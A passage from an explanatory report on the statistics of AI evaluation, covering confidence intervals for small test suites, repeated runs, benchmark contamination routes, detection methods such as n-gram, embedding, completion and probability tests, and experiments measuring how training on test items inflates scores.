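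$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}, \qquad s \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}.$$

For the shop, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points and the interval runs from 90.7% to 99.3%. A manager who requires at least 90% might conclude that the system qualifies.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using this interval for suites with fewer than a few hundred items, because it relies on the central limit theorem, which holds well only for large samples. In their simulations with 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. On a perfect score the standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the system could never fail. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which take a few lines of code. Wilson's interval for 95 out of 100 runs from 88.8%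 to 97.8%, so the true pass rate of the shop's system might well be below 90%.

When items come in groups, Miller recommends clustered standard errors. For each pair of items in the same group, the evaluator multiplies their deviations from the average score. The evaluator then sums these products, divides the sum by $n^2$, and adds the result to the squared standard error. If items in a group tend to pass or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction raised the standard error of an Anthropic model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

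This correction works well only with a reasonable number of groups. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 mathematics problems from only 10 templates, and the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score about half the time. Resampling whole templates, which serves the same purpose as clustered errors, raised this to 85%. Widening the ordinary interval using a correlation estimated on separate problems raised it to 93%. With 100 templates instead of 10, the spread of the scores fell from 9.2 points to 2.7.

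The right interval also depends on what the score should estimate. If the shop wants to know only how well the system does on these 100 requests, the choice of requests adds no uncertainty and the interval can be narrower. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly on a fixed benchmark but not on the wider population of similar questions. It recommends considering mixed models, which estimate both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. These gave narrower intervals in NIST's tests on 22 AI models, but they require extra assumptions.

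### More runs or more items

Running the system again on the same requests is usually cheaper than writing new ones. If each of $N$ items gets $R$ runs, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(B+\frac{W}{R}\right),$$

where $B$ is the variance between items in how often the system passes them and $W$ is the average variance between runs of one item. More runs reduce only the second term, while more items reduce both.

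Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the two terms by running 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. On about 80% of the problems, a model passed or failed all five times, so repetition had little variation to average out. Even an unlimited number of runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. Counting each model's 495 runs as separate items would have made the interval for predicting performance on new problems about half as wide as it should be.

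These results come from one benchmark, with settings that kept the models' answers fairly stable. Miller works through a case where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, and finds that repeating runs can remove up to two-thirds of the variance. On Zhou and colleagues' figures, a second run becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs.

For a clean pass, the shop should count requests, not runs. Three clean runs on each of 100 requests don't give the 1% bound that 300 different requests would, and if the suite has no blender requests, more runs won't test them. Reports should also make clear whether they count requests or runs. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful answers on 4 of 328 prompts after sampling five answers to each. Since the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers, readers can't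 work out how often a user would receive one.

Repetition is much more useful for comparing two systems on the same items. Difficult items tend to lower both scores, so much of the variation between items cancels out when the evaluator looks at the difference on each item. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that most of the remaining variation is usually between runs. On HumanEval, a suite of 164 coding problems, an ordinary comparison can detect a difference between two typical models only if it is at least about 11 points. Comparing them item by item and averaging over many runs lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, detecting a 3-point difference four times out of five still takes about 970 independent questions.

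Adding more items or runs will not correct a grader's bias towards one system's style of answer. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that only adding different graders reduces the resulting error. Repeating a rating with the same AI grader does little to reduce even ordinary mistakes. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same model were worth between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ratings.

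### Separating exposed items from the rest

Some items may tell the shop little because the system saw them in training or can pass them by a trick. If the shop knows which ones, it can separate them from the others. Let $e$ be the share of exposed or gameable items, $m$ the accuracy on those items and $a$ the accuracy on the rest. The overall score is then

$$s = e\,m + (1-e)\,a, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{s-e\,m}{1-e}.$$

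Suppose a system scores 80% overall and gets 95% right on the 30% of items that are exposed. Its accuracy on the rest is $(0.80-0.285)/0.70$, or about 74%. In a suite of 200 items, that means it gets 57 of the 60 exposed items right and 103 of the other 140. The Wilson interval for 103 out of 140 runs from about 66% to 80%, so the gap between 74% and 80% could be partly chance.

The 74% is correct for those 140 items, but it may be a poor estimate of what the system would have scored on all 200 without exposure. The exposed items may also be easier, for example because they are well-known exercises that many websites copy. If the system would have passed 54 of the 60 anyway, its score without exposure would have been 78.5%, and exposure added only 1.5 points. If the exposed items are unusually hard and it would have passed only 36 of them, the score would have been 69.5%. The formula can't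 distinguish these cases, so measuring how much exposure raised a score requires other evidence, such as results on new items of matched difficulty.

Qiu shows that differences in difficulty can easily look like the effect of a shared source. He grouped the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, by subject and difficulty and treated each group as if its problems shared a source. The design-effect formula predicted the spread of scores fairly well, but the extra spread disappeared when he kept the mix of subjects and difficulty levels fixed.

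The estimate also depends on finding all the exposed items. If the shop's search missed another 60, and the system got 95% of those right too, its accuracy on the remaining 80 items would be 57.5%.

### Cases that the suite could never include

Every calculation so far assumes that the test items come from the same pool as the cases the system will handle. A system could pass 300 items from a quiet week in March and still fail on every return of a Christmas present. If such returns make up a fifth of January's requests, the failure rate in January could be over 20%, even though the rule of three gave a bound of 1%.

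Kaur states that without an assumption linking the test cases to the cases that arise in use, a clean result puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use. Kaur also compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale of textual similarity, prompts within the test sets scored about 0.18 with each other but only about 0.06 with the real queries. However, those queries came from ordinary users, and the test prompts may be closer to what attackers write.

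The shop can at least allow for the gaps it knows about by assuming that the system fails every request of the kinds the suite leaves out. If its records show that these make up 5% of requests, and the bound for the other 95% is 1%, the overall failure rate could be as high as 6%. To bring that figure below 5%, the staff have to collect requests of the missing kinds.

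## Finding test items in the training data

Someone can correct a score for exposed items only if they can tell which items were in the system's training data. The shop took its 100 test requests from its own records, but Alder may still have trained on all of them if the shop gave it two years of old requests, including those 100, to help set up the system.

### How items get in

Test items enter the training data most directly through copies on the web, where developers collect much of their training text. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how copies of a new benchmark soon appear in code repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets. Some copies contain only the questions, which *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) calls input contamination, and others include the answers, which it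 calls input+label contamination. Forum threads and worked solutions can also give away an answer without repeating the question.

Test items can also enter the training data after the first round of training on web text. Developers then fine-tune the model on selected examples. Reddy and Karmakar (2026) note in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* that these examples may include benchmark questions, sometimes on purpose. Many developers also have a stronger model write training examples for a weaker one. If the stronger model has memorised a benchmark, it may reproduce the items in those examples, and the weaker model's developer may never notice.

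Finally, test items can be among the tasks used for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, compared this with fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on half the questions from six benchmarks, with answers written by a stronger model. Its average score was 8.8 points higher than that of a model fine-tuned on clean data. Using the test questions as reinforcement-learning tasks made no significant difference, though the training runs were short.

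Keeping a suite private closes only some of these routes. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies contamination by the precautions that fail to prevent it. Private items cannot leak as copies or paraphrases, but a private medical question based on a published case report is exposed as soon as somebody writes it, because the report may be in the model's training data. A question that asks for a prediction is exposed if the event happened before the training data ended. A new question may also follow a template that appears thousands of times in the training data.

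### Searching the training data

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words. To check for n-gram overlap, an evaluator strips punctuation and capitals from the test items and the training data, cuts each item into overlapping runs of, say, eight words, and looks for those runs in the training data. The evaluator flags an item if enough of its runs appear there. This method takes little computing power and finds close copies, but it can wrongly flag items that contain standard phrases or famous quotations.

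N-gram matching also misses paraphrases. "The box was unopened when it arrived, and I have used the blender every day since" and "I've been using the blender daily, though the packaging was sealed on delivery" share no three-word sequence. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model reached GPT-4's level on benchmarks after training on reworded test items that n-gram filters did not catch.

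Evaluators who don't have the training data can search the web for the test questions instead. Reddy and Karmakar did this for 513 questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. They flagged 13.8% of the questions because the top five search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. A match shows that the question is online, which makes exposure likely but does not prove that a particular developer used the page for training.

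Embedding search can find paraphrases. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The evaluator computes these lists for every test item and training passage, then retrieves the passages nearest to each item. A person or an AI model judges whether any of them has the same content as the item. This step is needed because texts with different content can also get similar lists, such as a request to return a used blender and a request to return an unused one. Researchers have used embeddings to find semantic duplicates in the open training data of the Olmo 3 models. A semantic duplicate is a training example that has the same content as a test item in different words or form.

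This method requires the training data and a lot of computing power. It can miss a duplicate that ranks just below the retrieved passages, and the judge can make mistakes. It can also miss translations of test items if the embedding model handles one of the languages badly. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) lists translations among the forms of contamination that are hard to catch by matching surface wording.

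Benchmark creators can make the search easier with a canary string, a long random code that they put in every file of the benchmark. Developers can then find and remove any file in the training data that contains it. Someone without access to the training data can give the model the start of the string and ask for the rest. A model is very unlikely to guess a long random code, so a correct completion is strong evidence that it trained on a page containing the string, though that page may only have discussed the benchmark. A failure to complete the string is only weak evidence that the model never saw the questions, because people who copy questions often leave out the string.

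### Using the model's probabilities

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. Some detection methods need these probabilities but not the training data, a level of access researchers call grey-box. White-box access covers the whole model, and black-box access covers only the text it produces.

Oren and colleagues proposed a test in 2023 that uses the order of the items. Many benchmarks are files of questions in no particular order. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to find the published order more probable than any other, whereas a model that trained on it may have learned which question follows which. The evaluator computes the probability that the model gives to the whole file in its published order, and then to $m$ random shufflings of the same items. If $k$ of the shuffled versions are at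 least as probable as the published one, then

$$p = \frac{1+k}{1+m}.$$

If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than any of 99 random shufflings, $p$ is 0.01. If the model has not seen the file and the order is arbitrary, the published version is one more random shuffling, so the chance of getting a $p$ of 0.05 or less is at most 5%. This limit on false alarms holds for any model, but not if the creators sorted the questions by topic or difficulty, because a model might assign a higher probability to a sensible order without having seen it.

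There is no similar limit on how often the test misses contamination. It can miss cases where a model was trained on the questions one at a time, or in a shuffled copy, because the model then learned nothing about their published order. The test also doesn't identify which items the model has seen.

Min-K% Prob, which Shi and colleagues also introduced in 2023, examines one text at a time. The evaluator takes the tokens that the model found least probable, for example the lowest 20%, and averages the logarithms of their probabilities:

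$$\text{Min-K\%}(x)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x_i\in E}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $E$ is the set of those tokens. Unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, while text it has memorised contains fewer, so a high average suggests exposure. But plain, predictable text also gets a high average, and the evaluator needs examples of seen and unseen text to know what counts as high. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes that such signals can be weak in modern models, in which seen and unseen examples become hard to tell apart.

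Dataset inference combines many weak signals of this kind. The evaluator scores a set of suspect items and a set the model has certainly not seen, then tests whether the suspect set scores as more familiar on average. The two sets must otherwise be alike. A variant called Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses another model to write the unseen set.

CoDeC puts another item from the same benchmark in front of each test item. Seeing an example of the format usually makes the test item more probable to a model that has never seen the benchmark, but it may not do so for a model that trained on the benchmark. The contamination score is the share of test items that become less probable after the example.

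### Giving the model part of an item

A simpler test is to give the model the first part of a question and see whether it can write the rest word for word. This requires only the model's text output, although a chat model may try to answer the fragment instead of continuing it. The test misses exposure to paraphrased questions, since the model may never have seen the published wording. OpenAI has used similar probing to look for memorised fixes in a coding benchmark.

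For a multiple-choice item, the evaluator can hide one of the wrong options, tell the model which option is correct, and ask for the exact wording of the hidden one. Someone who knows the subject can rarely guess how a test writer phrased a wrong answer. Reddy and Karmakar tried this on six models, which on average reproduced 14.2% of the hidden options exactly. They also hid a word in each question, and the models supplied the right word 47.4% of the time.

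Reddy and Karmakar counted a question as contaminated if a model supplied the hidden word or at least half the words of the hidden option, and arrived at 72.5%. This figure is too high to use as a contamination rate because they compared the models with random guessing from the whole vocabulary, and anyone who knows English can fill many such gaps from context. DeepSeek-R1 supplied none of the 513 missing words, while the other five models got at least half right. Reddy and Karmakar take this as a distinctive kind of memory, but a fault in how the test processed the model's answers seems more likely.

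Another approach, used in *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026), is to cut off a reasoning model's written reasoning and examine how the model answers without it. The method needed 50 to 100 items for a stable result using token probabilities, 200 to 500 using only whether the answers were correct, and about 1,000 if the evaluator had no answer key.

ConStat, by Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), looks for contamination using only models' scores. The evaluator tests the suspect model and several reference models on the benchmark and on a comparison set, such as reworded or newly written items. For example, reference models that score 60% on the comparison set might typically score 65% on the benchmark. A suspect model that scores 60% on the comparison set and 80% on the benchmark is then 15 points above the expected benchmark score, and ConStat tests whether chance could explain the difference.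 The method cannot detect exposure that did not raise the model's benchmark score, and if the reference models also saw the benchmark, their scores hide the effect.

### Qwen2.5 and MATH-500

The completion test produced one of the clearest cases of contamination. In 2025 several research groups reported that reinforcement learning improved the mathematics scores of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models even when the rewards were random or wrong. The same training did little for Meta's Llama models. Qwen2.5 may have been so good at mathematics that almost any further training brought out its ability, but Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that its training data had included the test questions.

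They used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. They gave the model the first 60% of each problem and let it continue by always choosing the most probable next token. They also tried shorter and longer fragments. In one example, the models were given only the first 40% of the problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, which asks when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and correctly answered 7. Llama 3.1-8B wrote a different question.

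The table shows how often each model wrote the rest of the problem exactly when given the first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

From the same 60% fragments, the Qwen model correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems, against 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen correctly answered only 2%. AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench came out after the Qwen2.5 models, so skill at guessing how mathematics problems continue cannot explain why Qwen did so much better on MATH-500. The models can sometimes guess the missing part when it is short. Given 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, Qwen completed 16.7% of the problems exactly and Llama 10%.

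Wu and colleagues then repeated the experiments with faulty rewards. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with random rewards and with rewards for matching a common wrong answer. But the model did much worse when the researchers wrapped questions in its official chat template, and much of the gain from training only brought its score back to its level without the template.

Wu and colleagues also built a test that no model could have seen, using a program to generate long arithmetic expressions at random. On this test, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They conclude that faulty rewards had helped the model recall MATH-500, and that researchers should not base claims about reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 and contaminated benchmarks alone.

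There is very strong evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen MATH-500, but weaker evidence that contamination explains all the gains from faulty rewards, because long arithmetic differs from competition problems in more ways than being new. Faulty rewards might also help a model use methods it already knows that work on competition problems but not on arithmetic. Repeating the training with new competition problems would be a better test.

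### How often the detectors are wrong

Contamination is harder to detect in most models than in Qwen2.5. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested CoDeC and two forms of dataset inference on 25 models. Of the 335 checks where the researchers knew the right answer, 201 (60%) gave correct results, and the rest were wrong or inconclusive.

The methods failed in different ways. Ordinary dataset inference got 28 of 32 checks right on an older family of research models, because the researchers had a comparable set of data that the models had not seen. On the newer OLMo 2 models, it wrongly reported that all three model sizes had trained on two benchmarks, MMLU and the reading test DROP. It had probably picked up differences between each benchmark's training and test questions. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference failed because its synthetic text was easy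 to tell from real text, and a benchmark has too few items to train a better generator. For the older models, CoDeC flagged all 32 sets as training data, although the models had trained on only half of them.

Paraphrased test items are harder to detect than exact copies. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, trained small models on the same reading questions in different forms and found that exact copies left the strongest traces and paraphrases left weaker ones. Accidental contamination may be even harder to detect. *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs* (2025) tested detectors on mathematics problems that had entered pretraining data naturally. None of the detectors could reliably separate contaminated from clean items, and combining them did not help much.

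Reinforcement learning can hide contamination that a detector would otherwise have found. Wang and colleagues tested ten detectors on a Qwen model they had fine-tuned on benchmark questions. They measured each detector's AUROC, the chance that it gives a seen item a higher score than an unseen one, where 50% is no better than guessing. A detector that uses the average probability of the text started at 75%. After the model was trained with reinforcement learning on clean problems, the detector's AUROC fell to 61%, and it approached 50% with longer training.

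Training on the test questions still raised the model's score, which was about 5 points higher than that of a model that went through the same two stages on clean data. Wang and colleagues traced the detector's decline to clipping, a common part of reinforcement-learning algorithms that limits how much any one update can change the model. When they removed clipping, the detector's AUROC fell by about 2 points instead of 14. In their analysis, clipping makes the probabilities of seen and unseen answers converge, which removes the difference that most detectors measure.

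As the last step of training, they also fine-tuned four strong reasoning models on benchmark questions with worked solutions. One model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, yet almost every detector did little better than guessing. The models had also become more confident on similar questions they had not seen, so confidence no longer distinguished the questions they had seen. A developer could therefore cheat this way with little risk of being caught by these methods.

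Reviews of the field reach similar conclusions. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues examined 50 papers in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* and found that detectors rely on assumptions that may not hold in other settings. A 2026 systematic review by Nourbakhsh and colleagues covered 55 studies. It concluded that no method is consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access and stages of training, according to Landgrebe and Smith's *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026).

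### What a negative result is worth

A detector may find nothing because the model is clean or because the detector is too weak. Shihab and colleagues give a way to tell how weak it is. Run the detector on items that the model is known to have seen and on similar items that it has not. Let $e$ be the difference between the two average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores for unseen items. If the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching contamination, the smallest share of exposed items that an audit of $m$ items can detect is about

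$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{m}}.$$

Suppose the shop uses a weak detector with $e = 0.5$ on its 100 requests. Then $\alpha_{\min}$ is about 0.5, so the audit would probably miss contamination unless Alder had trained on at least half of them. This assumes the shop already knows the average score for unseen requests. If it has to estimate that average from another 100 requests, the smallest detectable share rises to about 70%. With a suite of 1,000 items and the average already known, that share falls to about 16%.

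A completion test can do much better with exact copies. If a model exactly completes 4% of unseen items and 50% of seen ones, $e$ is about 2.3, and 100 items are enough to detect exposure of about 11%. The same test might have an $e$ close to zero for paraphrases, so the result should be reported separately for each kind of exposure.

The formula is only a starting point. Shihab and colleagues found that its recommended sample sizes were unreliable when small, failing in all nine cases they tried. They recommend simulating the audit on known items first. The formula also requires items that the model is known to have seen, which outsiders rarely have for a closed model. Without them, a negative result is usually inconclusive.

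### What developers disclose

The developer has the training data and could settle many of these questions, but published documents rarely describe what it did about contamination. Angulo and colleagues examined 38 documents, including 12 system cards, which are reports that developers publish about their models. To treat long and short documents alike, they looked only at the first capability score in each. They found that 5% of the documents fully described a control against direct contamination, such as an overlap check or a held-out set, and 21% mentioned one at all. System cards disclosed less overall than benchmark papers or outside evaluations.

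Some developers may do more than these figures suggest. A card can cover dozens of benchmarks in limited space, and it may describe controls for a benchmark other than the first. The two people who coded the documents also agreed on direct contamination only 69% of the time. But a buyer who reads a typical card still won't learn whether the developer searched for paraphrases, or whether it checked the fine-tuning data as well as the web text.

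Angulo and colleagues propose that developers report each type of contamination as controlled, not controlled or unknown. Under their proposal, developers would also explain each unknown by saying whether it was impossible to check, nobody checked, or the answer is confidential. The shop could ask Alder for the same information.

### Which checks to run first

Someone who has the training data can search it directly, and should do so before relying on any test of the model:

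1. List the data from every stage, including fine-tuning examples, synthetic text and reinforcement-learning tasks.
2. Search for canary strings and the names of benchmark files.
3. Run an n-gram search on questions and answers separately, to see which items leaked with their answers.
4. Run an embedding search on the remaining items, judge the nearest matches, and have a person check some of the verdicts.
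5. Add some reworded and translated test items to a copy of the data and count how many the search finds. This gives an estimate of what it misses.
6. Remove the matches before training. If the model is already trained, keep a list of exposed items. Chai, Zhe and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, warn that deleting them from the benchmark changes the test, and that this becomes unreliable when contamination is moderate or severe.

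Someone without the data has to start with what is publicly known:

1. Compare the date when the items became public with the date when the model's training data ends, and search the web for the items and their answers.
2. Ask the developer which stages of training it checked, by what method, and whether it looked for paraphrases.
3. Give the model truncated items, and do the same with newer items of the same kind and with another model. For multiple-choice items, hide wrong options as well.
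4. If token probabilities are available and the published order is arbitrary, run the item-order test. Use dataset inference only with unseen items from the same source.
5. Compare the model's scores on old and new items with those of other models, as ConStat does.
6. Report a negative result with the smallest share of exposed items that the checks could have found. If nobody can estimate that share, record the contamination status as unknown.

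## Measuring how much earlier exposure raised the score

If the shop finds all 100 of its test requests in Alder's training data, it still doesn't know whether seeing them in training raised the system's score. The system might have decided most of them correctly anyway, or later training might have removed any effect of having seen them.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reinforcement-learning data of Olmo 3 Instruct, an open model, contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a suite of logic-grid puzzles. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage of training. The leaked puzzles probably caused much of this increase, but the model also practised other tasks at that stage. Separating the two effects would require training a copy of the model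 without the puzzles.

The effect of exposure is the difference between the system's score and the score it would have had without the exposure, but for most systems only the actual score exists.

### Training with and without the items

Researchers who control the training data can measure the score a model would have gotten without earlier exposure to the test items. The most direct way is to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes those items. Measuring how the effect changes with the number of copies of each item in the data requires a separate model for each number, which is expensive and limits researchers to small models.

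A cheaper design uses a single model. The researchers assign the test items to groups at random, hold one group out, and add the other groups to the training data a different number of times. The effect of $k$ copies is then

$$\Delta_k = \text{accuracy on items added } k \text{ times} - \text{accuracy on held-out items}.$$

Random assignment should make the groups about equally hard. The design also assumes that training on one item doesn't help with another, so researchers remove near-duplicate questions first.

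The shop could do this with Alder. Before handing over its old requests, it could randomly remove 50 of the 100 test requests, then later compare the system's accuracy on the two halves. With accuracy around 95%, the difference would have a standard error of about 4.4 points, so the comparison would usually miss an effect of five points. Measuring an effect of that size would require several hundred requests in each half.

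### Mixing the MATH test into the training text

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained separate models with different numbers of copies of the test set from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. They mixed the 5,000 problems and their written solutions into the web text used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The number of copies ranged from none to 3,162, and the models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

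Models trained on up to 10 copies of the test set scored about as badly as those trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped almost to the maximum. This is a lot of leaked text for such short training runs. The largest model trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, so one copy of the test set was about 0.02% of its data and 100 copies were about 2%. For the smallest model, 100 copies were about a fifth of the data.

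Schaeffer and colleagues then reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers. On both versions, the contaminated models' scores fell to the level of the clean models' scores. They conclude that the contaminated models had memorised text without learning any mathematics from it. However, the clean models could solve almost none of the problems, which suggests that models of this size had little ability for the leaked solutions to build on. A larger model might learn a reusable method from the same text.

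It took much less exposure to change the models' token probabilities than to change their scores. With a single copy of the test set, almost all the models predicted the reference solutions better than a clean model could with unlimited computing power, if the trend among the clean models continued. But even 10 copies hardly changed how many problems they solved. A detector that uses token probabilities can therefore correctly detect that a model has seen the items, even if the exposure didn't raise its score.

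One reason for this gap is that the model has to write out a whole solution. If it has a 99% chance of writing each next token correctly, it will complete a memorised solution of 100 tokens about 37% of the time, but one of 400 tokens only about 2% of the time. In practice the chance of a slip usually falls as the solution goes on. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss at token $t$, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token, as

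$$\mathcal{L}_t \approx E + A\,t^{-\alpha}.$$

If $E$ is above zero, some risk of error remains at every token, and the chance of reciting the whole solution falls exponentially with its length. If $E$ is close to zero and $\alpha$ is greater than 1, the losses add up to a finite total however long the solution is, and the model can recite it to the end.

The chance of a slip also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable one. Raising the temperature to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. An evaluator could run a suite at both settings and treat an unusually steep drop as a warning sign of contamination, though results from these small models don't establish how steep a drop to expect from a capable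 model.

Further training could also reduce the effect. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on MATH's separate training problems, models previously trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test set got better at predicting its solutions, while those trained on more than 10 got worse. The heavily contaminated models were still learning from the new problems but also forgetting the solutions they had memorised.

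### How exposure fades

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, studied this forgetting with the single-model design. They took questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, held out 10,000, and scattered the rest through the training text, repeating some more often than others. The table shows accuracy in per cent for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common guideline named after the Chinchilla model.

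| Parameters | Held out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies of multiple-choice questions raised accuracy by 6 to 16 points, whereas 10 copies of MATH had almost no effect. A weak memory is enough in a multiple-choice test because the model only has to assign the right option a slightly higher probability than the others.

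The effect shrank when the models trained on more text. For the 124-million-parameter model, including 12 copies of each leaked question added 18 points after twice the Chinchilla amount of training. After 15 times that amount, the researchers could no longer distinguish the model's scores on the leaked questions from its scores on the held-out ones.

To find out why, Bordt and colleagues put all the leaked questions into one early part of the training, between the first and second Chinchilla amounts. After one more Chinchilla amount of clean text, the model still did better on the leaked questions. After five, the difference in accuracy was gone, even for questions it had seen 144 times. The clean text had to be new to the model. When the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens instead, the leak's effect stopped shrinking before it reached zero.

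They also tested OLMo-7B, a larger model. Training it on four copies of the questions from four benchmarks raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points. They then continued its training for 13% of what remained of the original run, and 87% of the gain disappeared. Scores on two of the benchmarks returned to normal, while scores on the other two were still about 2 points too high.

*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) later repeated the experiment and again found that the effect grows with the number of copies and fades with more training. But for questions repeated 144 times, the effect was still statistically significant after training on five times the Chinchilla amount of clean text. It was also significant for questions with the fewest copies, but not for those in between. Bordt and Pawelczyk attribute this to differences between the groups of questions.

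Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay, a routine step in training that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every update. If $\gamma_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$ and $\lambda$ is the weight decay setting, the direct contribution of an update made at step $t_1$ has shrunk by step $t_2$ to a fraction

$$w = \prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2}(1-\gamma_i\lambda).$$

In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, models forgot leaked questions faster than this fraction fell. They use the fraction as a rough guide to forgetting in models too large to retrain, and estimate that by the end of training Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data, and OLMo-7B the first 40%. This is an extrapolation, since early examples can also affect the direction of later training.

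A developer cannot rely on forgetting if the exposure came late in training. Fine-tuning examples come at or near the end, so little new text follows them. If Alder fine-tuned its system on the shop's old requests as the last step, there was no later training to make the system forget them.

### Why the same leak can matter or not

These results seem to conflict, since a few copies of a benchmark can add 15 points in one experiment and nothing in another. Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Contamination Paradox*, attribute the difference to a model's capacity (its number of parameters) and its incentive to memorise. Incentive is how much memorising the test items would lower the overall training loss, which depends on their share of the training data. The paper treats this share as a dose and the change in benchmark performance as the response.

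Ten copies of the MATH test set come to about 14 million tokens. That is 0.2% of the 344-million-parameter model's training text, but only about 0.0001% of the 15 trillion tokens reported for Llama 3 70B. Memorising the problems would hardly change the larger model's average loss. But Llama 3 70B has about 200 times as many parameters, so it can memorise more from the same ten copies.

In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, the effect of exposure grew with model size because larger models have more capacity, and it shrank with more training data because the copies made up a smaller share of it. Timing also mattered, which neither capacity nor share explains. The effect was smallest when the questions came mostly early in training and largest when they were spread evenly through it, larger even than when they were concentrated near the end. To estimate how much 12 copies of an item raised a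 score, an auditor therefore needs to know the model's size, the total amount of training data and when in training the copies appeared.

### A causal estimate for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes less compute than pretraining, so researchers can run controlled experiments on larger models. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) did this with tasks that no model could solve by ability alone. For example, a task might give the model four possible thresholds for filtering records (3, 5, 7 and 9) and a code that a private registry links to one of them. Without the registry, a model can only guess and will be right 25% of the time. Singh ran the program with each of the four values beforehand and kept the task only if exactly one value gave the correct output in every check.

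Singh created 2,048 such tasks, half using database queries and half using Python. For each type of task and each of two models, he trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that change how a model behaves. Adapter A learned the registry entries for half the tasks and adapter B those for the other half. Every task therefore had an exposed and an unexposed result from the same model, and the estimate is the average difference between them:

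$$\tau = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F}\left(\bar Y_f^{\text{exposed}} - \bar Y_f^{\text{unexposed}}\right),$$

where $F$ is the number of tasks and $\bar Y_f$ is the share of correct answers to task $f$ over 16 attempts. This removes differences in difficulty, and because both sides had an adapter, the act of fine-tuning cannot explain the result.

Exposure raised accuracy in all four combinations of model and task. The largest effect was 10.7 points, for Gemma 4 31B on database queries, and the smallest was 3.2 points, for Mistral 7B on the same tasks. On the Python tasks, Mistral gained more than Gemma, 7.2 points compared with 4.3. So even within a single experiment, the gain measured for one combination could not be used to correct scores for other models or tasks.

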